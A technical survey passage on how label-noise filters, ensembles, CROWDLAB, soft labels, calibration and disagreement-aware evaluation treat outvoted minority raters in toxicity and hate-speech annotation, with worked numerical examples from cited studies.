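If a rater's "toxic" label has a w of 0.9 and the model predicts 0.2, the target drops from 1 to 0.28. Jinadu and Ding (2023), in *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets*, warn that this can erase minority opinions, because they tend to have high losses on subjective data. Their version predicts each rater's labels separately and adds a setting for how strongly the model's prediction counts. Higher values push more dissenting labels towards the majority class. A developer can use the setting to choose how much dissent to keep, but it doesn't identify which dissenting labels are mistakes.

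In their data, a label's loss is also only loosely related to whether it matches the majority. In a corpus of hateful posts from the social network Gab, 55.4% of the labels in the low-loss cluster matched the majority, compared with 48.9% in the high-loss cluster. In GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions in Reddit comments, the figures were 52.8% and 48.7%. Correcting the high-loss cluster would therefore change many majority labels as well as outvoted ones.

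### Votes of an ensemble

An ensemble filter trains several classifiers, which may differ in their random starting weights, their design or the part of the data they are trained on. Each one predicts a label for every example. The filter drops a recorded label if most of the classifiers predict a different one or, under a stricter rule, if all of them do.

Ten classifiers trained on the same ratings of coded insults will all learn a probability of toxicity near 0.2 and vote "not toxic" unanimously. If each classifier were wrong one time in five and their errors were independent, all ten would be wrong about one time in ten million. But they learn from the same ratings, so their agreement adds no evidence about whether the outvoted raters made a mistake. It shows only that the result doesn't depend on chance variation in one training run, which is still useful because a single badly trained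 classifier may flag labels for no good reason.

The votes are more informative when each classifier learns from a different rater. In the pool of ten raters from the discussion of reliability scores, three recognise a coded insult and seven don't. Ten classifiers, each trained on one rater's labels, would give three predictions near 1 and seven near 0. The average would be about 0.3, the same as a shared model's prediction, but the individual predictions would show that the pool is divided. If instead all ten raters misclicked at random 30% of the time, each classifier would predict about 0.3.

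Weak Ensemble Learning keeps disagreement in the ensemble instead of filtering it out. Huang, Abeynayake and Cui (2025), in *Weak Ensemble Learning from Multiple Annotators for Subjective Text Classification*, train up to ten language models and combine their predictions in a weighted average. In the Random version, each model trains on one randomly chosen label per text. In the TopAnn version, each model trains on all the labels from one of the busiest raters. They compared the two versions on Arabic tweets about women (ArMIS), abusive conversations with chatbots (ConvAbuse), tweets about Brexit (HS-Brexit) and tweets on divisive American topics (MD-Agreement).

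In the table, F1 measures how well the predictions match the majority labels, and higher is better. Distance measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the raters' label distribution. It runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Dataset | F1, Random | F1, TopAnn | Distance, Random | Distance, TopAnn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArMIS | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.530 | 0.549 |
| ConvAbuse | 0.933 | 0.931 | 0.175 | 0.165 |
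| HS-Brexit | 0.911 | 0.893 | 0.273 | 0.238 |
| MD-Agreement | 0.816 | 0.767 | 0.365 | 0.416 |

Only TopAnn trains the models on different annotators' labels. In the Random version, every model samples from the whole pool, so each would again learn to predict about 0.2 for the coded insults, and the differences between models come mostly from random sampling. When one of a comment's five labels is outvoted, there is an 11% chance that none of ten models is trained on that label.

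TopAnn came closer to the label distribution on HS-Brexit, where the same six people labelled every tweet, and on ConvAbuse, which had eight raters in all. It did worse on MD-Agreement, which had 670 raters, because ten models could represent only 1.5% of them and a rater who labels few tweets never gets a model. Weighting can also remove dissent, since the method drops models whose weight falls below a small limit and chooses the weights partly by how well the ensemble matches the majority labels. It may therefore drop a model trained on the labels of a frequent dissenter.

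Ensembles of this kind require labels that can be traced to individual raters. Xu, Theune and Braun (2024), in *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, ranked their models by accuracy on validation data and kept the best ones. On chatbot conversations with eight identified raters, the ensemble predicted the label distribution best when they kept all eight models, and it did better than a single model trained on that distribution. On hate speech tweets with anonymous raters, each model learned from a mixture of people's labels, and the ensemble did worse than the single model. The conversation dataset was also much smaller, so anonymity may not explain the whole difference.

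### CROWDLAB

CROWDLAB combines a classifier's prediction with the raters' votes. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, in *Utilizing supervised models to infer consensus labels and their quality*, calculate the probability of each label k as a weighted average:

p(k) = [w_M × p_M(k) + Σ w_j × p_j(k)] / [w_M + Σ w_j]

Here p_M(k) is the classifier's held-out prediction, and the sums run over the raters of the item. P is the average share of raters who agree with the majority label. If rater j chose label k, p_j(k) equals P. If not, it equals 1 − P divided by the number of other labels. The weights are

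w_j = 1 − (1 − s_j)/(1 − B)

w_M = [1 − (1 − A)/(1 − B)] × √n

where s_j is how often rater j agrees with other raters of the same items, A is how often the classifier matches the majority label, B is how often one would match it by always giving the most common label, and n is the average number of labels per item. The label with the highest probability becomes the consensus label. If even that probability is low, the item is a good candidate for another look.

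In a hypothetical example, two of three raters recognise a coded insult and label it "toxic". B is 0.70, P is 0.95 and A is 0.94. The two raters each agree with other raters 84% of the time, which gives each a weight of 0.47. The third agrees 93% of the time and has a weight of 0.77. Based on the raters alone, the probability of "toxic" is 54%, so the consensus label is "toxic". The classifier gives "toxic" a probability of 0.2 and has a weight of 1.39. Including it lowers the combined probability to 39% and changes the label to "not toxic". The classifier learned its estimate from a pool in which most people missed the insult, so that majority's view in effect overrides the two raters who recognised it.

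The weights also cause problems when toxic comments are rare. If 95% of comments are harmless, a rater who agrees with others 93% of the time gets a weight of −0.4, although many careful raters would agree with others at that rate. Software that uses the formula has to set a minimum weight.

Goh and colleagues tested CROWDLAB only on photographs of everyday objects and animals, using a dataset that deliberately included labels from the least accurate raters. With the weaker of their two classifiers, the 100 majority labels that CROWDLAB scored lowest contained about 18 times as many errors as 100 random ones. The 100 labels ranked lowest by rater agreement alone contained about six times as many errors as the random ones. Nearly everyone would accept the same answer for these pictures after a second look, so the results don't show how the method treats people who would still disagree.

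### Confidence in outvoted labels

Anand and colleagues found that a model's confidence in a text's label tended to be lower when raters were divided. They trained a language model, RoBERTa, separately on three datasets, using one aggregated label per text and not the individual votes. The datasets were 10,440 tweets labelled as offensive or not, 45,318 posts judged for intent to offend, and 39,565 posts labelled as hateful, neutral or supportive. The correlations between the model's confidence in the aggregated label and the share of raters who agreed with the majority were 0.44, 0.37 and 0.45, respectively.

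Correlations of this size mean that rater agreement accounts for only 14% to 20% of the variation in confidence. Many low-confidence texts are hard for other reasons, such as unusual wording, so filtering by confidence isn't the same as filtering by disagreement.

The researchers then trained DisCo, a per-rater model that receives the rater's identity along with the text. Overall, it was less confident in outvoted labels than in labels that matched the majority. But on texts where RoBERTa's confidence in the aggregated label was below 0.5, DisCo was more confident in the outvoted labels. Anand and colleagues conclude that the per-rater model learns something from labels that majority voting discards.

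This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. In the two datasets with only two labels, whenever RoBERTa's confidence in the majority label was below 0.5, its confidence in the outvoted label was above 0.5. A second model given the same text would tend to predict the outvoted label too, even if it had learned nothing about individual raters. A better test is whether DisCo confidently predicts different labels for different raters of the same text. It did so for a notable minority of disputed texts in the two-label datasets, but for only about 12% in the third, where raters had given an average of 17 labels each.

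In some of the examples, filtering favours an outvoted rater. One post used an anti-gay slur and told its target to burn in hell. One of the raters labelled it "offensive", but its aggregated label was "supportive". RoBERTa gave the aggregated label a low probability because the wording resembled that of other abusive posts, so a filter on aggregated labels would have removed an obvious mistake by the majority. Filtering helps outvoted raters in this way when the abuse is explicit enough for the classifier to recognise it from other posts.

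Anand and colleagues also looked at the opposite case, in which RoBERTa was confident in the majority label and DisCo gave the outvoted label a probability below 0.1. They suggest that these outvoted labels are wrong. That may be true of the label from a rater who found a remark about sarcasm on Twitter offensive, but a low probability doesn't prove it. They left differences between demographic groups to future work.

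Research has since moved towards modelling disagreement directly. In their 2026 survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens describe a growing number of models that predict the spread of labels instead of one true label.

### When filters discount minority-group raters

A confidence filter removes improbable labels, regardless of who gave them. It removes a larger share of a minority group's labels when the group's members judge some content differently from other raters, are few among the raters of that content, and give labels that the classifier can't connect with one another. A group whose views differ may not lose more labels if it has many raters. For example, if women are half the raters, and 60% of women and 40% of men call a comment toxic, the classifier learns a probability of 0.5 for each label, and a filter with a cutoff of 0.3 removes neither. When the filter does remove a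 group's labels, it may keep those of members who disagree with the rest of the group.

The filter drops dissenting labels whether they are "toxic" or "not toxic", but the effect on users differs. If 80% of raters label a reclaimed anti-queer slur toxic and the rest, most of them queer, label it not toxic, the filter drops the "not toxic" labels, which pushes the prediction towards 1 (toxic). The platform then removes more posts by queer people.

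Average removal rates can hide much of this. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of the rater pool, and 60% of its members but only 10% of other raters call a certain kind of comment toxic. The classifier learns to give "toxic" a probability of 0.15 on these comments, so a filter that drops labels below 0.3 removes every "toxic" label. The group loses 60% of its labels on these comments and the others lose 10%, although most of the removed labels came from people outside the group. If such comments make up 5% of each rater's labels and everyone loses 2% of their labels elsewhere, the group loses 4.9% of its labels overall and the others lose 2.4%, which might not worry a developer who sees only the overall rates.

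No published study appears to have measured how often confidence filters remove the labels of different rater groups. The closest figures concern majority votes. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) found that in SBIC, the dataset of posts judged for intent to offend, 17.4% of Black raters disagreed with the final label at least once, compared with 12% of white raters. These percentages count raters rather than labels, and raters who label more posts have more chances to be outvoted, so the figures give only a rough idea of what a filter would do.

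*Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) found that removing ratings that were out of line with the rest improved a classifier of moral language on three datasets. The paper warns that such a rule could remove the contributions of particular demographic groups, but does not measure this effect. It suggests discarding a weighted portion of ratings from each group or giving priority to ratings by minorities. Most developers couldn't follow this advice with existing data, because many hate speech datasets include nothing about their raters and others leave out the relevant attribute. Wang and colleagues found that only six of 135 datasets reported raters' sexual orientation.

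### How many mistakes filters find

Even where a right answer exists, filters miss many errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) ran confident learning with default settings on 40,000 scanned pages labeled by document type. A review had found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the pages. Confident learning found less than a quarter of these pages with each of eleven classifiers, and its estimates of the error rate were two to six times too low. Flagging every page where the classifier disagreed with the label caught between 23.5% and 38.4% of the wrong labels, but roughly half or more of the flagged pages had correct labels.

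Classifiers can learn systematic errors as easily as correct labels, and they no longer assign a low probability to an error they have learned. A developer who estimates an error rate with confident learning may therefore mistake a poor dataset for a good one.

Newer filters are faster and more accurate on tasks where each item has one right answer, but they still depend on that condition. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes an audit that needs only the finished model and takes 14 seconds for 5,000 images, while confident learning trains four more models and takes about 23 minutes. When the errors mostly confused particular pairs of labels, the new audit separated wrong from right labels better in every run.

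Filters also flag different labels than people do. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the label errors confident learning flagged in a set of photographs differed from the ones humans recognised.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether such methods can tell an error from a different but valid answer. In their sentence-inference data, they counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it stood by their explanation a month or more later. Of 878 labels, 129 were errors. They then used several methods to rank the labels from most to least suspicious. Data maps and the other conventional error detectors did significantly worse than large language models and people. GPT-4 was the best automatic system but still did worse than the human raters. The language models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones would probably do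 better. The detectors' weakness is harder to fix, because they use probabilities and not the reasons people give for their labels.

### Using a filter with checks

Filtering makes most sense when errors are common and raters have a clear rule to apply. Large networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise wrong labels later, so removing the errors can improve predictions on new text. Northcutt and colleagues improved a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews this way. If the flagged labels include ten careless ones for every one that reflects considered disagreement, deleting them all will usually do more good than harm. But the filter doesn't measure that ratio, so the developer has to find it out by other means.

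To check whether a filter is removing minority views, a project can compare removal rates across rater groups, separately for each kind of content and each group the content targets. A large gap shows which labels to review, but it doesn't prove that the filter is removing considered judgements, since members of a group may have misunderstood an instruction. Projects that don't know their raters' demographics can still check whether the filter keeps removing the same person's labels on the same kind of comment.

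Reading a sample of the removed labels gives more direct evidence. Reviewers should see the written rule, if there is one, and any reason the rater gave. The sample should include enough comments about each target group, and some reviewers should belong to that group. A panel that misses the same coded language as the rater pool will approve the filter's mistakes.

Repeat labels can help distinguish random mistakes from settled minority views, which the classifier could not tell apart. Suppose a project asks 30 raters whose "toxic" labels the filter removed to judge the same comments again some weeks later. If the original labels were misclicks and everyone misclicks a fifth of the time, about six raters will choose "toxic" again. If the labels reflected settled views, nearly all 30 will. Thirty extra ratings are enough to distinguish these extremes.

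A project can also use a filter to choose which labels to check instead of which to delete. In the example with 10,000 ratings, the classifier that couldn't recognise coded insults flagged 340 labels. Asking the raters to label those comments again would add 3.4% to the number of ratings. They would repeat about three of the 140 slips on harmless comments and nearly all of the 200 considered judgements. The project could then correct the slips and have someone who knows the code review the remaining labels.

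## Training and testing on the full spread of ratings

A developer who doesn't want to guess which outvoted labels are mistakes can keep them all and train the classifier on each item's label distribution. If two of five raters call a comment toxic, the training target becomes 40% toxic and 60% not toxic. This keeps both deliberate disagreement and misclicks in the data. Whether it changes what happens to the comment depends on how the platform uses the classifier's score.

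### Learning from a split vote

The usual loss for a label distribution is cross-entropy:

L = −Σ q_k log p_k

Here q_k is the share of raters who chose label k, and p_k is the probability that the model gives to that label. With a majority label, one q is 1 and the rest are 0, so the formula shrinks to the familiar −log p. If p is the predicted probability of "toxic", the two losses for the comment with the 3–2 split are

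majority label: −log(1 − p)

label distribution: −0.4 log p − 0.6 log(1 − p)

| Predicted probability of "toxic" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the label distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

Training on the majority label pushes the predicted probability down, because the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches zero. Training on the label distribution pushes it toward 0.4, where the loss is lowest, so a prediction of 0.1 would rise instead of falling further.

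Training on every rating as a separate example has the same effect, as long as each comment has the same number of raters. Otherwise, comments with more raters get more weight in training.

With soft labels and no filter, the model still predicts about 0.2 for a coded insult that a fifth of raters recognise. Rating mistakes scattered across all harmless comments barely change its predictions. Soft labels therefore preserve a minority judgement best when it follows a pattern that the model can learn from the text.

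Soft labels don't always match the share of raters who chose each label. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained on hate speech posts with one to five raters each and converted the vote counts with the softmax function, which turns any set of numbers into probabilities. A 3–2 split becomes 0.73 to 0.27, so the minority gets less weight than its 40% share of the votes. A unanimous vote of three becomes 0.95 to 0.05, which allows for the possibility that another rater would have disagreed.

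In *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) learn a weight for every vote on every comment. They adjust the weights until the classifier does well on a small set of comments with known labels, with most emphasis on the group with the highest loss. The method assumes that one of the raters' labels is correct. On HateXplain, they used the majority vote as the true label, so the procedure rewards weights that favour the majority even though the training targets are soft.

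Most datasets have three to ten raters per item. In *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data*, Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues (2023) consider this far too few to represent a population. Their method, CrowdOpinion, groups items with similar wording, similar votes or both, and gives every item in a group the group's average label distribution. On all six of their social media datasets, the best model trained on these averages predicted label distributions better than a model trained on each item's own votes.

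Grouping comments by wording is risky for coded insults, though. If a coded insult is grouped with many harmless comments, averaging the group's ratings nearly erases the votes of the raters who recognised it.

### From a predicted split to a decision

Suppose the model predicts the annotators' split perfectly and gives the 3–2 comment a toxicity score of 0.4. A platform that removes comments scoring above 0.5 would leave this one up, as it would after a majority vote. With two labels and a threshold of 0.5, an accurate estimate of the split always leads to the majority's decision. The training data and the score still reflect the minority's judgement, but it doesn't affect whether the platform removes the comment.

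Setting the threshold according to how bad each kind of mistake is can change whether the platform removes a comment. If leaving a toxic comment up is c times as bad as removing a harmless one, and the platform treats the score as the probability of toxicity, it should remove comments with a score above 1/(1 + c). With c = 2, the threshold is 0.33 and the platform removes the comment. A model trained on majority labels might have given the comment a score of 0.05, and then it would have stayed up even with the new threshold.

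A lower threshold, like the rule that counts any single flag, helps only dissenters who see more harm than the majority. It doesn't protect a comment that uses a reclaimed slur if most raters call it toxic. The score also doesn't show whether the 40% who objected to a comment belong to the group it targets or have misread it. Instead of moving the threshold, a platform can handle comments with middling scores differently, for example by adding a warning or asking a moderator to review them.

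### Cyberbullying on Instagram

Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, measured how well classifiers reproduce the spread of ratings and how much of that requires new training. They used Instagram threads from 2013 to 2015. Five crowd workers in the United States rated each comment as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe, using a rubric with an example for each level of severity.

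The main experiments used 9,553 comments that at least three raters had called cyberbullying and that had a single most common severity level. All five raters chose the same level for only 392 of them, or 4.1%. Krippendorff's alpha for the three severity levels was 0.19. Of the pairs of labels that differed, 68.7% were only one level apart. But when the majority called a comment severe, 27% of the dissenting labels were "mild".

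This sample included only comments that most raters had labeled as bullying, so a comment that two of five raters considered bullying counted as harmless and was not in the test. For the remaining comments, the researchers left "not cyberbullying" votes out of the distribution. The results therefore concern how bad a comment is once most raters agree that it is bullying. They provide little evidence about raters who are outvoted on whether a comment is bullying.

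Bisharat and colleagues compared 11 classifiers built on the same language model. The five best had macro F1 scores between 0.68 and 0.70 when measured against the majority label. A standard classifier trained on majority labels scored 0.682, and one trained on label distributions scored 0.696. A developer looking only at these scores would have little reason to prefer one over the other.

To compare the predicted spread with the raters' own, they used the Brier score, where lower is better and zero is a perfect match:

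Brier score = Σ (p_k − q_k)²

If three raters choose "moderate" and two choose "severe", a model that gives "moderate" a probability of 100% has a squared error of (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)², or 0.32. A model that predicts 10% mild, 60% moderate and 30% severe has a squared error of 0.02. Both models have the same most probable label, so their accuracy is the same.

The table compares versions of one classifier, from the one trained on majority labels to the best one. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement each version achieves.

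| Version | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| With temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
| With a map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| With a map fitted to label distributions | 0.144 | 67% |
| The same kind of map, plus training on label distributions | 0.137 | 70% |
| Estimated limit with five raters | 0.069 | 100% |

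Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so 49 to 1 becomes 7 to 1. This makes an overconfident model less certain about every comment without changing which label is most probable. The researchers fitted the temperature to majority labels, so the largest improvement in the table came without any information about how raters had split.

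The maps are a more flexible kind of calibration. They use 12 numbers to recalculate the three probabilities, so they can, for example, move probability from "mild" to "moderate" across the whole dataset. Fitting the map to the raters' distributions instead of the majority labels lowered the Brier score from 0.164 to 0.144. Training the classifier on the distributions too lowered it to 0.137. The second gain was small but appeared with all five random seeds. Without calibration, the classifier trained on distributions scored 0.155, worse than the 0.144 for the classifier trained on majority labels and calibrated to the distributions.

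Bisharat and colleagues also found that one label per comment is almost enough to fit the map, with a Brier score of 0.146. The label has to come from an individual rater, because a majority label omits the minority votes. A platform could therefore calibrate a classifier by buying a single rating for each of many comments, although it would learn nothing about the disagreement on any particular comment.

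The pattern held only partly on other data. Temperature scaling achieved 63% of the possible improvement on a dataset about irony and 27% on one about abuse of chatbots. The map didn't improve either result further, but training on distributions raised the totals to 67% and 32%. Training on distributions had no clear benefit on the 487 Instagram comments with a "severe" majority, where a missed case matters most.

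### Confidence and human disagreement

A model can get a good average Brier score without identifying which comments raters disagree on. Bisharat and colleagues replaced each prediction of the majority-trained classifier with the average rater distribution for the label it had predicted. Every comment the classifier labelled "moderate" therefore got the same three probabilities. This crude rule scored 0.154, about the same as the uncalibrated classifier trained on label distributions.

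They then compared the classifier's uncertainty with the raters' disagreement on each comment. The correlation was about 0.12, whether the classifier was trained on majority labels or distributions, and calibration raised it only to 0.14. Using the model's uncertainty to pick out contested comments scored 0.54, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. With only five raters, the measure of human disagreement is noisy, which lowers the correlation, but the model's confidence was still a poor guide to which comments were contested.

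The classifiers trained on distributions fitted 3–2 splits best, with Brier scores of 0.06 to 0.07, and unanimous comments worst, at 0.32 to 0.34. They rarely predicted near-certainty, even for clear-cut comments.

Whether a classifier captures a minority view depends on which comments it predicts raters will disagree about. A calibrated classifier that can't distinguish a coded insult from ordinary teasing will give both the same probability of being rated severe. Its predicted share of dissent across the dataset can then be correct, even though its prediction for the insult doesn't reflect what the raters who recognised it knew.

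### One prediction for two groups

The Instagram data doesn't identify its raters, so Bisharat and colleagues used the irony dataset, EPIC, to compare men and women. The two groups called nearly the same share of items ironic (32.3% and 30.4%), but their majorities differed on 26% of items. Some of those differences come from chance, as with any two small panels.

The table shows how far the predictions were from each group's label distribution, as Brier scores.

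| Classifier | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 |
| With calibration | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| Trained on label distributions | 0.205 | 0.244 |

Both groups had statistically significant gains from training on distributions. But the gap between the groups was 0.037 for the calibrated classifier and 0.038 for the one trained on distributions, a difference that wasn't significant.

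A shared model gives one distribution per item, so it can't match two groups that see the item differently. Suppose 20% of men and 60% of women call a reply ironic. If each group supplies half the ratings, the model learns 0.4 and has a Brier score of 0.08 for both. If women supply only a quarter, the model learns 0.3 and scores 0.02 for men and 0.18 for women. So even when training keeps every vote, a small group gets predictions that mostly reflect other people's ratings.

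EPIC is limited evidence about moderation because misclassifying irony rarely harms anyone, and women aren't necessarily a minority of its raters. Bisharat and colleagues add that some of the gap may come from having fewer ratings from one group or more disagreement within it.

### Abstaining on contested comments

Khurana and colleagues tried soft labels on 52,292 posts from HateXplain and a second hate speech corpus. The model's predictions came slightly closer to the raters' distributions, with little change in macro F1, but it remained highly confident about many contested posts. They attribute this to the small number of raters per post.

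Their alternative, Crowd-Calibrator, estimates how a crowd would vote and lets the classifier decide only when its own prediction is close to that estimate. It works in four steps:

1. Train a classifier on majority labels in the usual way.
2. Find raters who have each labelled more than 2,000 posts in other hate speech datasets, and train a small model to imitate each one.
3. For a new post, combine these models' predictions into an estimated crowd distribution.
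4. Measure the distance between the classifier's prediction and the crowd estimate, add the classifier's own uncertainty, and abstain if the total is too high.

The uncertainty term is necessary because the classifier and the crowd estimate can agree perfectly on a probability, such as 0.55, that doesn't support a clear decision. The next table shows one version of the method applied to four invented posts. Distance is the difference between the two probabilities, uncertainty is the entropy of the classifier's prediction, and the cut-off is 0.5.

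| Classifier | Crowd estimate | Distance | Uncertainty | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 | decide |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | abstain |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 | abstain |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.05 | abstain |

In the middle two rows, the method abstains because it predicts that the crowd will split. In the last row, it predicts that nearly all of the crowd will disagree with the classifier, so the more likely problem is a classifier error.

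Khurana and colleagues compared Crowd-Calibrator with the simpler rule of abstaining whenever the classifier's highest probability is low. On posts like those in the training data, the two methods performed about equally. The classifier could label 69.8% of posts with Crowd-Calibrator and 69.3% with the simple rule while being right on 90% of the posts it labeled. The simple rule worked worse for the model trained on soft labels, which could label only 32% of posts at 95% accuracy, compared with 48% for the model trained on majority labels.

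Crowd-Calibrator did better than the simple rule on three unfamiliar hate speech datasets. One measure was accuracy averaged over all possible shares of posts left to the classifier. It rose from 0.57 with the simple rule to 0.73 with Crowd-Calibrator on HateCheck, a set of test posts, and from 0.70 to 0.72 and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the other two datasets. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported results for the set of imitated raters that worked best on each dataset.

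The estimated crowd consists of only 24 raters. If none of them recognises a coded insult, the estimate will show unanimous agreement that the insult is harmless, and a classifier that predicts the same label will apply it. Adding raters who know the code would help, but each needs to have labelled a great many posts.

Bisharat and colleagues tested whether knowing how much raters disagreed would help choose which comments to send to moderators. They sent 30% of comments to moderators and measured the classifier's accuracy on the rest. Accuracy was 77.0% when they chose comments by the classifier's confidence, 75.0% when they chose by the raters' actual disagreement, and 77.2% when they combined the two, which was not a significant improvement over confidence alone. They recommend choosing comments by confidence and showing moderators the predicted distribution of ratings. But accuracy here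 means agreement with the majority label, so the test can't show how often each method would have picked comments on which the outvoted rater was right.

Abstaining helps only if the people who review the comment make a better decision, as Khurana and colleagues acknowledge. Review also takes time. On a platform with a million comments a day, sending 30% to moderators at 30 seconds each would take 2,500 hours of work daily, or more than 300 eight-hour shifts. While a comment waits for review, the platform has to decide whether to leave it visible.

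A moderator who doesn't recognise a coded insult only adds another vote to the majority, so the choice of reviewer matters too. Reviewers need the surrounding thread, the policy and, for some comments, a colleague who knows the target group's language. A predicted distribution of ratings may help them, but Bisharat and colleagues, who didn't test it on moderators, warn that it could also bias them. A moderator who sees that 80% of ratings are predicted to be "harmless" may not look for why the other 20% would differ.

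### Testing without one right answer

*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argues that researchers who preserve disagreement in training should also preserve it in testing. Otherwise, the wrong model can get the better score. Suppose 60% of people would call each comment in a test set toxic, and the panels labeling the comments are so large that the majority label is always "toxic". A model that gives every comment a 0.6 probability of being toxic matches public opinion exactly. But its expected calibration error, a common measure of the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is 0.4, because its confidence is 60% and its accuracy is 100%. A model that gives every comment a probability of 1 gets a perfect score. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) objects to the measure for this reason.

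In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) recommend scoring a classifier against one rater at a time and averaging the scores. They prove that the average is an unbiased estimate of how often the classifier will agree with a random member of the population the raters come from. Majority labels exaggerate the more common answer and can reverse the ranking of two classifiers.

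Suppose 60% of people find each of 70 comments toxic, and nobody finds another 30 toxic. One classifier labels all 100 comments toxic, and another labels none of them toxic.

| Scored against | Always "toxic" | Never "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Individual raters | 42% | 58% |
| Majority of 3 | 45% | 55% |
| Majority of 11 | 53% | 47% |
| Majority of everyone | 70% | 30% |

The second classifier agrees with more people, but the first wins once the panels are large enough.

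This advice suits descriptive labelling, where each rater's judgement counts. If a written policy determines the right answer, Resnick and colleagues recommend getting correct labels for at least a sample, since no number of raters guarantees that classifiers will be ranked correctly. They make an exception for projects whose teams consider it worse to get an obvious case wrong than a borderline one. Scoring against individual raters then makes sense even under a written policy, because mistakes on comments that 90% of raters agree about lower the score more.

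Rater equivalence expresses a classifier's performance as a number of people, the size of the smallest panel whose combined votes predict another rater's label as well as the classifier does. An early Jigsaw classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia had a rater equivalence of 4.2 as released and 7.6 after calibration, with wide margins of error. The other rater comes from the same pool as the panel, so the figure measures how well the classifier predicts that pool's opinion. It may be much lower when the classifier is used to predict the opinion of a group that the pool hardly includes.

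### Errors by rater group

Averaging over individual raters still gives a small group little weight. If a classifier agrees with 50% of the labels from a group that makes up a tenth of the raters, and with 90% of the labels from everyone else, its average agreement is 86%. Reporting agreement separately for each group reveals the gap. As with a filter's removal rates, the comparison should also separate comments by target group.

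Small panels limit such comparisons. Even a model that knew exactly how the whole population would vote couldn't match a sample of five people. If a share q of a group calls a comment toxic and n of its members rate it, the expected Brier score of this perfect model is

2q(1 − q)/n

With q = 0.4, the limit is 0.06 for a group with eight raters per comment and 0.24 for a group with two. A developer who compared the raw scores would conclude that the model represented the second group four times as badly, although it represented both perfectly. Bisharat and colleagues recommend comparing each group's score with its own limit.

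Adding comments to the test set gives a better estimate of a model's average error but doesn't show what a group thinks of any one comment. If 20% of the annotator pool recognises a coded phrase, 33% of randomly drawn five-person panels will include nobody who recognises it. The test then counts the comment as unanimous and penalises a model that correctly predicts some dissent.

Bisharat and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by hiding one label per comment and predicting it with either the classifiers or the distribution of the remaining labels. The classifiers had a Brier score of 0.49 and the distribution had 0.61 (lower is better). A few votes are such a rough guide to the next rater's label that a model trained on thousands of other comments can predict it better.

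### Distances and the LeWiDi tasks

The Brier score ignores the order of the labels. If three raters choose "moderate" and two choose "severe", a model that predicts 60% moderate gets the same score whether it puts the other 40% on "mild" or on "not cyberbullying". For ordered scales, the Wasserstein distance multiplies each piece of misplaced probability by the number of levels it has to move. In this example, a prediction of 100% moderate scores 0.4 because 40% has to move one level, while a prediction of 60% moderate and 40% mild scores 0.8 because 40% has to move two levels.

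The Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) shared tasks, in which research teams compete on the same data, have helped develop such measures. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes three editions. The only subjective task in the 2021 edition was about humour. The 2023 edition covered misogyny, hate speech and offensive language, and scored predicted distributions by cross-entropy. The 2025 edition used distances between distributions instead of cross-entropy, which can behave counterintuitively as a test score. It also scored predictions of each rater's label.

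The 2025 tasks covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference, so their results don't show which method works best on hate speech. The three leading teams all predicted individual raters' labels first, then combined them into a distribution. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the tasks didn't test how well these systems would predict new raters' judgements.

### The disagreement deconvolution

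Scoring a classifier against raw individual labels penalises it for not predicting misclicks. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to remove such noise from the test data and keep the raters' stable opinions. They defined a rater's primary label as the one that person would choose most often if they judged the same item repeatedly without remembering their earlier answers.

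The method starts with how often raters contradict themselves. If a person departs from their primary label with probability f, two of their labels on the same item differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f), which gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2

The repeated labels in the hate speech experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues give an f of 0.15. For two labels, the method then corrects the observed share of votes for a label:

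corrected share = (observed share − f)/(1 − 2f)

Negative results become zero. With f = 0.15, an observed 40% becomes 36%, 20% becomes 7%, and anything up to 15% becomes zero. This is a sensible correction for random slips, but if a tenth of the pool consistently recognises a coded insult, the formula removes their judgement as noise. Gordon and colleagues reduce this risk by estimating f separately for items with different levels of disagreement, since people probably contradict themselves less on clear-cut items. The risk remains if the few dissenters are more consistent than the average for such items.

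Many datasets contain no repeated labels. For these, Gordon and colleagues estimate f from which annotators tend to agree with each other, much as a recommender system predicts a viewer's taste from the tastes of similar viewers. They note that this works poorly for a person whose opinions are stable but don't match those of any group, so a lone expert may look like a careless rater.

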